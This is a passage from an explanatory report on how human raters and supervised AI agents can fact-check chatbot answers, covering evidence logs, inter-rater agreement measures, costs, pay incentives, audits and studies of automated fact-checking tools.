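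A rater could still fill in the columns without opening any sources, so the form also needs an evidence log. For each claim, the rater pastes in the link and the deciding passage, or lists the searches that failed. Another person can then check the entry in about a minute.

Rashkin and colleagues' timings give a rough upper limit on how much time a log adds. Raters in their pilot, who had to explain their verdicts in writing, took an average of 375 seconds per chatbot reply. When the main work began without written explanations, the average was 137 seconds, and it later fell to 73. Some of the initial drop of about four minutes must have come from practice, and pasting a passage is quicker than composing an explanation, so a minute per claim seems a fair guess for a log.

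Giving raters a "could not verify" option takes no extra time and prevents some guessing. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29% of the claims they checked, and a form that offered only "true" and "false" would have forced them to guess on these. Lazy raters may overuse the option, so the form should require anyone who chooses it to record their searches and give a reason, such as a paywall or conflicting sources. The company can also compare how often different raters choose it for the same claims.

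If developers score "could not verify" the same as "true" in training, they can reward the chatbot for making claims that nobody can check. If they score it the same as "false", they teach the chatbot to avoid correct but obscure information. Raters also need a separate "not checked" label, because developers who treat unchecked claims as true will train the chatbot on errors that nobody looked for.

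Three levels of seriousness are probably enough for rating errors. An error is minor if the reader would still reach the same conclusion, material if it would mislead them, and dangerous if acting on it could injure someone or cost them a lot of money. Choosing a level takes seconds, but raters will disagree, as the vets who judged harm did. When they do, the company has to revise its examples for each level.

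Good writing should not make up for a dangerous error in the overall score. Google similarly gives harmful web pages the lowest score, whatever their other qualities. A form could cap the overall score automatically when the rater records such an error.

### Second checks, appeals and corrections

A second rater who repeats every check costs as much as the first, so most companies could afford this only for a sample. Rechecking 10% of the claims adds about 10% to the bill. The second rater should reach a verdict before seeing the first rater's, to avoid relying on it the way Spiegel TV's staff relied on Der Spiegel's checkers.

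The sample also needs to include claims that the first rater accepted, a step the broadcasters left out of their review. When two raters disagree, a third person can settle the matter using their evidence logs.

Raters also need a way to appeal, especially if the company scores them against answers it believes to be correct, because those answers will sometimes be wrong or out of date. The appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original verdict, as Der Spiegel's commission wanted complaints to bypass the author. Each appeal might take 15 minutes, but requiring raters to supply a link and a passage should keep appeals few.

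Correcting a rater's verdict in the database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so the developer needs to know which training runs used the verdict and make sure the next one uses the corrected version. If the mistake came from a shared note or an unclear instruction, someone has to fix that too. A list of corrections would show which kinds of claim raters most often get wrong, information that few of the newsrooms in Borel and colleagues' survey collected.

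### What raters cannot borrow from newsrooms

Calling sources does not fit into this workflow. A call can take days to arrange, and a council would soon stop answering if hundreds of raters called about the same lake. Real users may also not want a stranger to discuss their questions with anyone. A small research desk could instead call about a few claims that appear in many answers and could do serious harm, then share the results with all raters.

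Nor can a rater question the writer, and an answer's citations are a partial substitute at best.

Shared notes on publishers can give raters some of a fact-checker's knowledge of sources, but they can't replace the long experience that helps a fact-checker sense when a figure is implausible or a study conflicts with decades of research.

Both manuals let raters decline work that is too specialised. Google's search raters can release a task because they "lack expertise", and Rashkin and colleagues' raters could flag it. This is better than guessing, but dropping the hardest items makes the results look better than they should unless the evaluators report how many they dropped. Google's chatbot raters were told to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. A company could let raters pass a single claim to a specialist and finish the rest themselves, though it would have to pay the specialist.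 This works only if raters recognise which claims are beyond their expertise, and a rater with no medical training may not notice that a medical claim needs a specialist.

### How far professional checkers agree

Comparing two checkers' verdicts is a cheap way to look for problems, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 claims:

| | Checker B accepts | Checker B rejects | Total |
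|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A accepts | 82 | 5 | 87 |
| Checker A rejects | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 claims, but each accepts 87% of claims, so they would agree 77.4% of the time even if they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would accept a claim 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time, and both would reject it 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time.

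*Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeds this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The purpose of the exercise is to find false claims, and kappa is much lower than 90% because the checkers agreed on only eight of the 18 claims in the table that at least one of them rejected.

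If Checker B had accepted every claim, the two checkers would still have agreed on 87, but kappa would have been zero. Most claims in AI answers are true, so a company that monitors only percentage agreement could give good marks to a rater who accepts everything without opening a link.

Kappa depends on how common errors are, so it is risky to compare kappas from sets of answers with very different error rates. If the checkers had both accepted 45 claims and both rejected 45, again with five disagreements each way, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa also can't show whether the raters are right, because two raters who miss the same error still agree.

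Rashkin and colleagues' results show that gap between agreement and accuracy. Pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a source supported a text, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.69 to 0.79. Raters agreed less often with the consensus of two of the researchers, 78% of the time for chatbot replies and 86% for news summaries (alphas of 0.54 and 0.61). The raters tended to be more lenient. For example, they might accept a source that mentioned only "Adams" as support for a statement about John Adams, while the researchers wanted to be sure it meant the same person. These figures are rough because there were only 50 texts of each kind.

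Professional fact-checkers also disagree fairly often. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range. The abstract of an earlier version, given in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52 and described this as much lower than social scientists usually accept.

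Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger sample. They used software to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 cases and concluded that only one was a real contradiction.

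Different rating scales explained 98 of these disagreements. In another 57, the claims were similar but not the same. For instance, Snopes checked whether five people died during the riot at the US Capitol, while PolitiFact checked whether only one did. Different timing explained some of the others.

A further 59 cases came from differences in focus. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim "False" and PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Counting such cases as agreement is fair when measuring whether fact-checkers contradict each other on the facts. But it is too generous for a rater workflow, because a developer training on those labels would receive two different verdicts.

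In Lee and colleagues' breakdown, differences in scales and wording account for 155 of the 228 disagreements, about two-thirds. A company can largely remove both causes with a form that gives raters the same scale and the same written claim. Differences in focus are harder to remove, but discussing examples may help, as it did when Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators compared their reasons for labelling sentences.

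Fact-checkers also rarely choose the same claims to check. Lim found that only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both organisations, and Lee and colleagues found a match at PolitiFact for just 6.4% of Snopes's claims. The overlap can be much larger for a single prominent speaker. In *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) report that the Washington Post had also checked 77.4% of the Donald Trump statements that PolitiFact checked.

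Raters who choose their own claims would have the same problem. If two raters each pick five of an answer's 20 claims at random, they will share only 1.25 claims on average. To measure agreement, the company has to assign both raters the same claims.

### What the checking would cost

A time budget shows how much of this a company could afford. Suppose that an answer contains 20 claims and that each takes six minutes to check:

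- one minute to find the passage on the cited page
- one and a half minutes to learn who publishes it
- two and a half minutes to look for a better or independent source
- one minute to record the evidence.

Checking the whole answer then takes two hours, and checking five selected claims takes 30 minutes. Google's generalist raters earned $16 an hour at first, so the full check would cost $32 in wages and the selective check $8. One of those raters had 15 minutes, which would be enough to check two claims.

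The six minutes per claim is an assumption, and at 3 or 12 minutes the totals would halve or double. The totals also leave out the time needed to read the answer and list its claims. But several claims may cite the same website, and the rater has to investigate its publisher only once.

For 1,000 such answers, a company could choose among these plans:

| Plan | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 20 claims in every answer | 2,000 | $32,000 |
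| Check five claims in every answer | 500 | $8,000 |
| Check five claims in 900 answers and all 20 in the other 100 | 650 | $10,400 |
| The same, with a second check of 10% of the claims | 715 | $11,440 |

Checking only a few claims per answer misses many answers that contain errors. By the sampling formula given earlier, if every answer contains two false claims and raters check five claims at random, about 550 of the 1,000 answers will show no error. Choosing high-risk claims instead may catch more, but raters can't measure the improvement without also checking the remaining claims.

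For the same $8,000, the company could instead check 250 answers fully. Either way, raters would examine 5,000 claims and find about 500 errors. Spreading the work over 1,000 answers gives a better estimate of the share of the chatbot's claims that are false, because errors probably cluster in some answers and a small sample could contain too many or too few of those. The company needs full checks to estimate the share of answers that contain a material error.

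The mixed plan seems the best choice for most purposes. Raters check a few claims in every answer, and the fully checked sample shows how many errors these partial checks miss. The company has to draw this sample at random, as Der Spiegel's commission proposed for its weekly extended check, and raters should not know in advance which answers it will include.

Many raters compare two answers to the same question, which doubles the number of claims to check. They can save time by starting with the claims the answers disagree on. A false claim that appears in both still matters for accuracy, but it gives no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

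### Pay, time limits and audits

A rater will not follow a slow procedure for long if the company pays for speed. Suppose it pays $4 per answer. A rater who skims each one in five minutes earns $48 an hour, while one who spends half an hour checking five claims in each earns $8. Paying by the claim would remove some of this pressure but reward raters for splitting sentences into needlessly small claims.

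Hourly pay is safer if the time limit matches the work. A 15-minute limit on a 30-minute task has about the same effect as a low rate per answer. Some limit is still useful because a rater could otherwise spend all afternoon on one difficult claim. When time runs out, raters should be able to mark the remaining claims "not checked" without a penalty, or they will have a reason to invent verdicts.

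Companies can check whether raters notice errors by mixing in test answers whose errors they already know. If 5% of the answers are tests, they take up 5% of the budget. The test set must also include sound answers, or a rater could get full marks by rejecting everything. It also has to be large. A rater who catches 70% of errors in the long run will usually score between 50% and 90% on 20 test errors, too wide a range for deciding whom to dismiss. With 100 test errors, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%.

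Raters may learn to recognise the test answers, particularly if the errors are cruder than real ones or the company reuses the same answers. Real errors that professional checkers have found make better tests than invented ones.

To check how a rater worked, an auditor opens a random selection of links from the evidence log and looks for the recorded passages. For 5,000 checked claims, auditing 5% of the entries at a minute each would take about four hours. Audits catch invented evidence but not real passages copied from a bad source, so they do not replace second checks. Counting the pages a rater opens would be a poor substitute for either, because Yazan and colleagues found no link between opening more web pages and choosing the right answer.

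A small audit can overstate the quality of raters' work. In Rashkin and colleagues' project, a team leader reviewed 4% of the judgements on chatbot replies and found 99% of them satisfactory. For descriptions of tables, the leader reviewed 26% and found 96% satisfactory. The researchers thought the larger sample was probably more representative. Their nine raters were full-time employees with a supervisor and training for the task. The results show that people without a background in linguistics can do such work consistently, but not that thousands of contractors would do so under time pressure.

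Companies should be wary of paying bonuses for agreement with other raters. If most raters skim, a careful rater who finds an error will be in the minority and lose the bonus. A bonus for errors that a second checker confirms, with a deduction for false alarms, is closer to what the company wants.

### A trial that could test the workflow

There is little direct evidence on whether this workflow would make raters more accurate. Lateral reading courses have helped students, and Rashkin and colleagues showed that trained raters can judge support fairly consistently. But none of the studies described so far randomly assigned paid raters to different forms, time limits or pay schemes and counted the errors the raters found.

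A company could run such a trial with about 100 of its raters. It would randomly give half of them a simple form with an overall score, and the other half the form with the evidence log and separate columns. Within each half, some raters would have 15 minutes per answer and others 30. The time limits need to vary because the longer form may work only when raters have more time, and extra time might help just as much without that form. All raters would get the same training and hourly pay.

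Professional checkers would first verify 400 real AI answers, half of them with a material error. Each rater would judge 80 of these, drawn at random, so about 40 would contain an error. For each answer, the rater would finish by stating whether it had a material error and where. Both groups need this final question because otherwise raters with a longer form would record more errors simply because they had more places to record them.

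The main result would be the share of material errors that each group found. The company would also have to count the sound answers that each group wrongly marked as having an error, since the new form might merely make raters suspicious. Repeating the test after three months with new answers would show whether raters were still checking or had learned to fill in the form without doing so.

One hundred raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors found, assuming that differences between raters account for about a tenth of the variation in results. At $16 an hour, the raters' 3,000 hours would cost $48,000. Verifying the 400 answers with Niwa and colleagues' method, at roughly $85 each, would add $34,000, for a total of $82,000 before the repeat.

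Even a clear success would not show whether the chatbot improves. To test that, the developer could train a separate reward model on each form's verdicts, use each model to train a copy of the same chatbot, and have professional checkers compare the two copies' answers to new questions.

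## Fact-checking done by AI agents under human supervision

In the workflow described so far, a rater does all the searching. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do much of it, leaving the rater to judge what the agents found.

### Eighty-two photographs overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) argues that fact-checking has already moved from manual work to AI agents. Caulfield, who developed SIFT, spent about a month building a fact-checking agent and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. He then gave it 82 photographs from the social network X and left it running overnight, and it was finishing the next morning.

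One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also pointed out Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, although the Xbox version was not due in North American shops until June 2005. A person can confirm both points in a few minutes by opening the links, but might never have thought to look up the Xbox date. Human supervision of agents makes sense mainly because people can often check evidence much faster than they can find it.

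Caulfield expects fact-checking to survive as a profession, but he predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising large batches of automated checks. He says the agent's output still "requires human validation".

This is one developer's account of his own tool. Caulfield read all 82 reports and thought them brilliant, but he doesn't say how many contained errors or how he tested them, and he chose the examples. Many of the reports also relied on earlier fact-checks by people. Photographs may suit an agent especially well, since the original of an altered picture is often somewhere online. For example, the agent found the original of a picture that showed the wrestler John Cena in a red dress.

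### RealTiCheck and seven professional fact-checkers

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) compares a program, RealTiCheck, with professional fact-checkers on recent claims. RealTiCheck turns each claim into five search questions, some of them meant to find evidence against it. It takes the first ten results for each question, splits the articles into passages and has a language model decide whether the passages support the claim. The program marks the claim as supported, without judging whether it is true, when the share of favourable evidence reaches a threshold the user sets.

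Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article from the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, gives some of the detailed results. Two checkers judged each claim, and a third person decided the 47 cases (27%) where they disagreed. Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings about as often, but Lee and colleagues attributed most of those differences to rating scales and wording. Here both checkers judged the same sentence, so they more likely disagreed because little evidence exists about a day-old claim.

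The researchers report how well the program matched the checkers as an F1 score, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the claims marked "supported" that the checkers also found to be supported. *Recall* is the share of the claims the checkers found to be supported that the program also marked that way. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

RealTiCheck scored an F1 of 0.83 when it required 25% of the evidence to be favourable, and 0.87 on the 127 claims where the first two checkers agreed. F1 does not count claims correctly marked as unsupported, so the 0.87 does not mean that the program agreed with the checkers 87% of the time, as the university's press release said.

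RealTiCheck's F1 of 0.83 is weak evidence that it can tell supported claims from unsupported ones, because a program that marked every claim "supported" without searching could score about as well or better. At one setting, according to Sprawdzam To, the checkers found support for 84% of the claims that RealTiCheck marked "supported", but also for about 70% of those it marked "not supported". If the two figures cover all the claims, the checkers found support for between 70% and 84% of them. A program that marked every claim "supported" would then have a recall of 1, a precision in that range and an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91.

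The program's precision of 0.88 at a stricter setting, which required 75% favourable evidence, is more convincing because approving everything would not have achieved it. The checkers' 73% agreement also looks weaker if they chose between the same two verdicts as the program. Chance would then explain much of it, and their Cohen's kappa was probably below 0.5.

A "supported" verdict from such a program gives a rater a useful lead, but "not supported" may only mean that the search failed or was run too early. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a bridge closure that the authorities confirm an hour after the check. A "supported" verdict can also be wrong when the passage confirms only part of the claim.

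### Better evidence or better reasoning

An agent can fail because it doesn't find the right evidence or because it misreads what it finds. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, concluded that finding evidence was the main difficulty. They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings on its six-point scale, and compared all of them on 6,137 claims. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings:

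| What the model had | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim and the name of whoever made it | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Built-in step-by-step reasoning | 0.06 higher on average |
| Web search, two OpenAI models | 0.35 and 0.50 higher |
| Web search, two Google models | Lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's articles | Up to 0.90; an average rise of 233% |

The good results in the last row don't show that a model can weigh evidence on a claim that nobody has checked before. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the software retrieved six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. The model mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. That ability is still useful, since Caulfield says most fact-checking repeats earlier work.

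Web search helped OpenAI's models more than the averages suggest. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives a starting score of 0.27 for the best set-up, which used GPT-4o, so search alone would have raised its score to about 0.77. Part of this gain must have come from finding the published verdict, because GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Google's two models almost never gave a link.

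All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have followed. Testing newer models on the same claims would not give a fair comparison, because their training data may include the verdicts. *VeriTaS* (2026) introduces a test meant to avoid this problem by adding new claims every quarter. The test has 24,000 claims so far, from 108 fact-checking organisations.

A later experiment gave models the evidence but not the verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims, each with evidence that people had collected and some irrelevant passages, and asked for one of four verdicts. Even with suitable evidence, a small model was right on only 186 claims (62%). A model from the same family with three times as many parameters was right on 156 (52%), largely because it declined to decide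 more often. These were open models that can run on a single machine, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

Current commercial models also make mistakes when they are given the source. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested whether their company's fact-checking engine, which combines three models, could tell if a document supported the claim paired with it. On 29,320 claims, its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published result in mid-November 2026. Its scores ranged from 60% to 91% across the eleven sets of claims. The leading systems all scored about 60% on the hardest set, so some of its human labels may be debatable.

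The kinds of mistake matter more to a company that wants to use such a tool. Two of the engine's three models were fast and cheap, but each alone caught only about 67% of unsupported claims, while accepting about 89% of supported ones. When both were confident that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims. A company might let software approve that fifth and send the rest to a slower model or a person. It would first have to measure the error rate on its own chatbot's answers, because the 98.7% depends on what share of the claims are supported.

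### When one model checks another

Using an AI model to judge a chatbot's answer is partly circular. The two models may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, or their searches may turn up the same bad source. In either case, the checker's approval adds little evidence that the answer is true.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which ten are false, and a second model that checks them misses one false claim in ten. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, it will approve about one of the ten false claims. If the checker would make half of the same errors as the chatbot, it will approve at least five. A company using both models can't tell which case it is in from how often they agree.

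Different models often make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Another study they cite found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In their own experiment, one model audited the findings of others, and replacing the auditor with a model from a different family did not make the results more accurate or more independent. A company therefore can't assume that using a checker from a different developer will prevent shared mistakes.

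However, current models disagree on many real questions. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that five leading models, all with web search and reasoning, gave the same verdict on only 37% of 997 claims that people had submitted to the company's fact-checking platform. On 23% of the claims, at least two models' verdicts were two or more steps apart on a five-point scale. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so confidence was little help in finding the disputed claims. Five-way agreement on a five-point scale is a strict standard, and the comparison doesn't show which model was right. But disagreement is still an easy and useful way to identify claims that a person should check, though agreement is weaker evidence that a claim doesn't need checking.

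This circularity does most harm when the verdicts become training data, because the chatbot can then learn the errors that its checker misses. A person who clicks "approve" without looking at the evidence does nothing to prevent this, though the company may record the result as a human judgement. OpenAI avoids the problem by forbidding its reviewers to use AI, but they lose the time an agent could save them.

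When one model checks another's answer, a person can check both by comparing the claim with evidence that neither model wrote. This is practical only if the agent stores the passage behind each verdict, with its link and date. Suppose the agent checks the claim that Mayor Reyes called Lake Orrin "safe for everyone". It reports "supported" and stores this sentence from a local newspaper: "The lake is safe for everyone who can swim well, Reyes said." The rater sees at once that the chatbot cut the quotation short. If the agent had reported only "supported, 95% confident", the rater would have had to repeat the search to find the mistake.

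Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that a quoted passage appears on the page. A person still needs to read the surrounding text, because software can't confirm that the passage means what the agent took it to mean. That person should see the passage before the agent's explanation. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, while retrieved passages were safer.

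Hobbs and Hinson's engine can produce reports that list the sources, the passages and whether each one supports or contradicts the claim. They did not use these reports in their test, so the results don't show whether the reports help people catch more errors.

A stored record is also limited to what the agent found. A rater who reads nothing else is in much the same position as Der Spiegel's checkers when they followed Relotius's advice on which details to verify. The agent should list its searches, including the ones that failed, and the rater should sometimes run a new search.

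### The division of work

The evidence so far suggests roughly this division between an agent and the person supervising it:

| Task | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Lists the claims and suggests which are risky | Decides which errors could hurt the user |
| Searching | Finds earlier fact-checks, documents and contrary evidence | Runs a new search for a sample of claims |
| Reading | Stores the passage that seems to settle the claim | Opens that source and reads around the passage |
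| Corroborating | Groups pages with the same wording or owner | Asks how each writer could know |
| Deciding | Proposes a verdict or reports that it can't reach one | Gives the verdict and answers for it |

Even if an agent can easily check every claim, a human rater can't open every source and has to choose which of the agent's verdicts to examine. The rater can choose by likely harm, as in *Fact-checking what matters*. The agent may miss some of that harm because it lacks context. For example, it may not know that a user who asks about swimming is planning to take a toddler.

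A source is decisive if finding it wrong or misread would change the verdict. An agent may attach eight links to a claim, but the rater usually needs to open only the one or two decisive ones. For the 2004 photograph, those would be the Gomez interview and the announcement of the Xbox release date.

Software can help spot evidence that shares an origin. Hobbs and Hinson's engine counts such evidence only once, provided that something reveals the common origin. A newspaper that rewrites a council's press release in its own words may leave no trace of the source, but a person who knows how local papers work would suspect that the story came from a press release.

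Somebody also has to be responsible for the verdict, explaining it on appeal and correcting it if it is wrong. Wineburg and McGrew thought that fear of the consequences of a mistake helped make fact-checkers careful. An agent has no job to lose, and a rater who approves hundreds of its verdicts a day may not feel responsible for any of them. Recording which source the rater opened for each verdict would make the rater's responsibility more real.

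The public seems to expect a similar division of labor. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 291 people in the United States tended to trust AI more for scanning large numbers of posts for warning signs, and humans more for piecing evidence together. The experiment is evidence only of what people believe, and Caulfield's agent did piece evidence together rather well.

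If an agent does the searching and recording, a rater might need two minutes per claim instead of the six in the earlier time budget for checking by hand. The rater would use that time to open the decisive source, read the passage and think about where it came from. An answer with 20 claims would then take 40 minutes instead of two hours, and cost about $11 in wages instead of $32. In a 15-minute task, the rater could examine seven claims instead of two. The two-minute figure is a guess, and a company under pressure to save money could easily cut the time to ten seconds, which would leave the rater approving the agent's findings without checking them.

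### What happened to people who relied on a chatbot

Supervising an agent requires skills that people have less need to practise when they use the agent. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people from the United States and Britain for four weeks to see whether working with a chatbot improved their own judgement. In each of three sessions, held in weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants first judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those items again, and then judged new ones without help.

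With the chatbot, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy in the unaided test at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often as the weeks passed.

The 15-point fall compares two tests that each came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a comparison with performance before the study. The better measure of lasting skill is how people did at the start of each session, before they had any help. That score fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). So the study gives no sign that people learned to detect fakes, but it doesn't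 clearly show that they got worse at it.

The study also had no control group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so tiredness, boredom or harder items in week 4 could have caused some of the decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of it, since people seemed to recover between sessions.

The study is still a warning about raters who only approve an agent's verdicts. The researchers had removed the items that their chatbot got wrong, so agreeing with it was nearly always right. A rater's agent will sometimes be wrong, and the rater is there to notice those errors. After months of mostly correct verdicts, even careful people could start approving everything.

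The kind of help may matter. In conversations where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse at spotting fakes during the conversation but better afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers tested many such patterns, and this one was only just significant (p = 0.047), so it may be a coincidence. The approach would still be easy to try with raters. The form could show the claim and the stored passage, ask whether one supports the other, and reveal the agent's verdict only after the rater has answered. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it gives the company a judgement that the agent has influenced only through its choice of passage.

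A company could test whether its raters are losing the ability to check answers on their own by having them check a few each week without the agent and comparing the results over several months. It would also need a comparison group of raters who never use the agent, which the MIT study lacked. The test answers could include mistakes by the agent, such as citing a real passage that supports only half of the claim.
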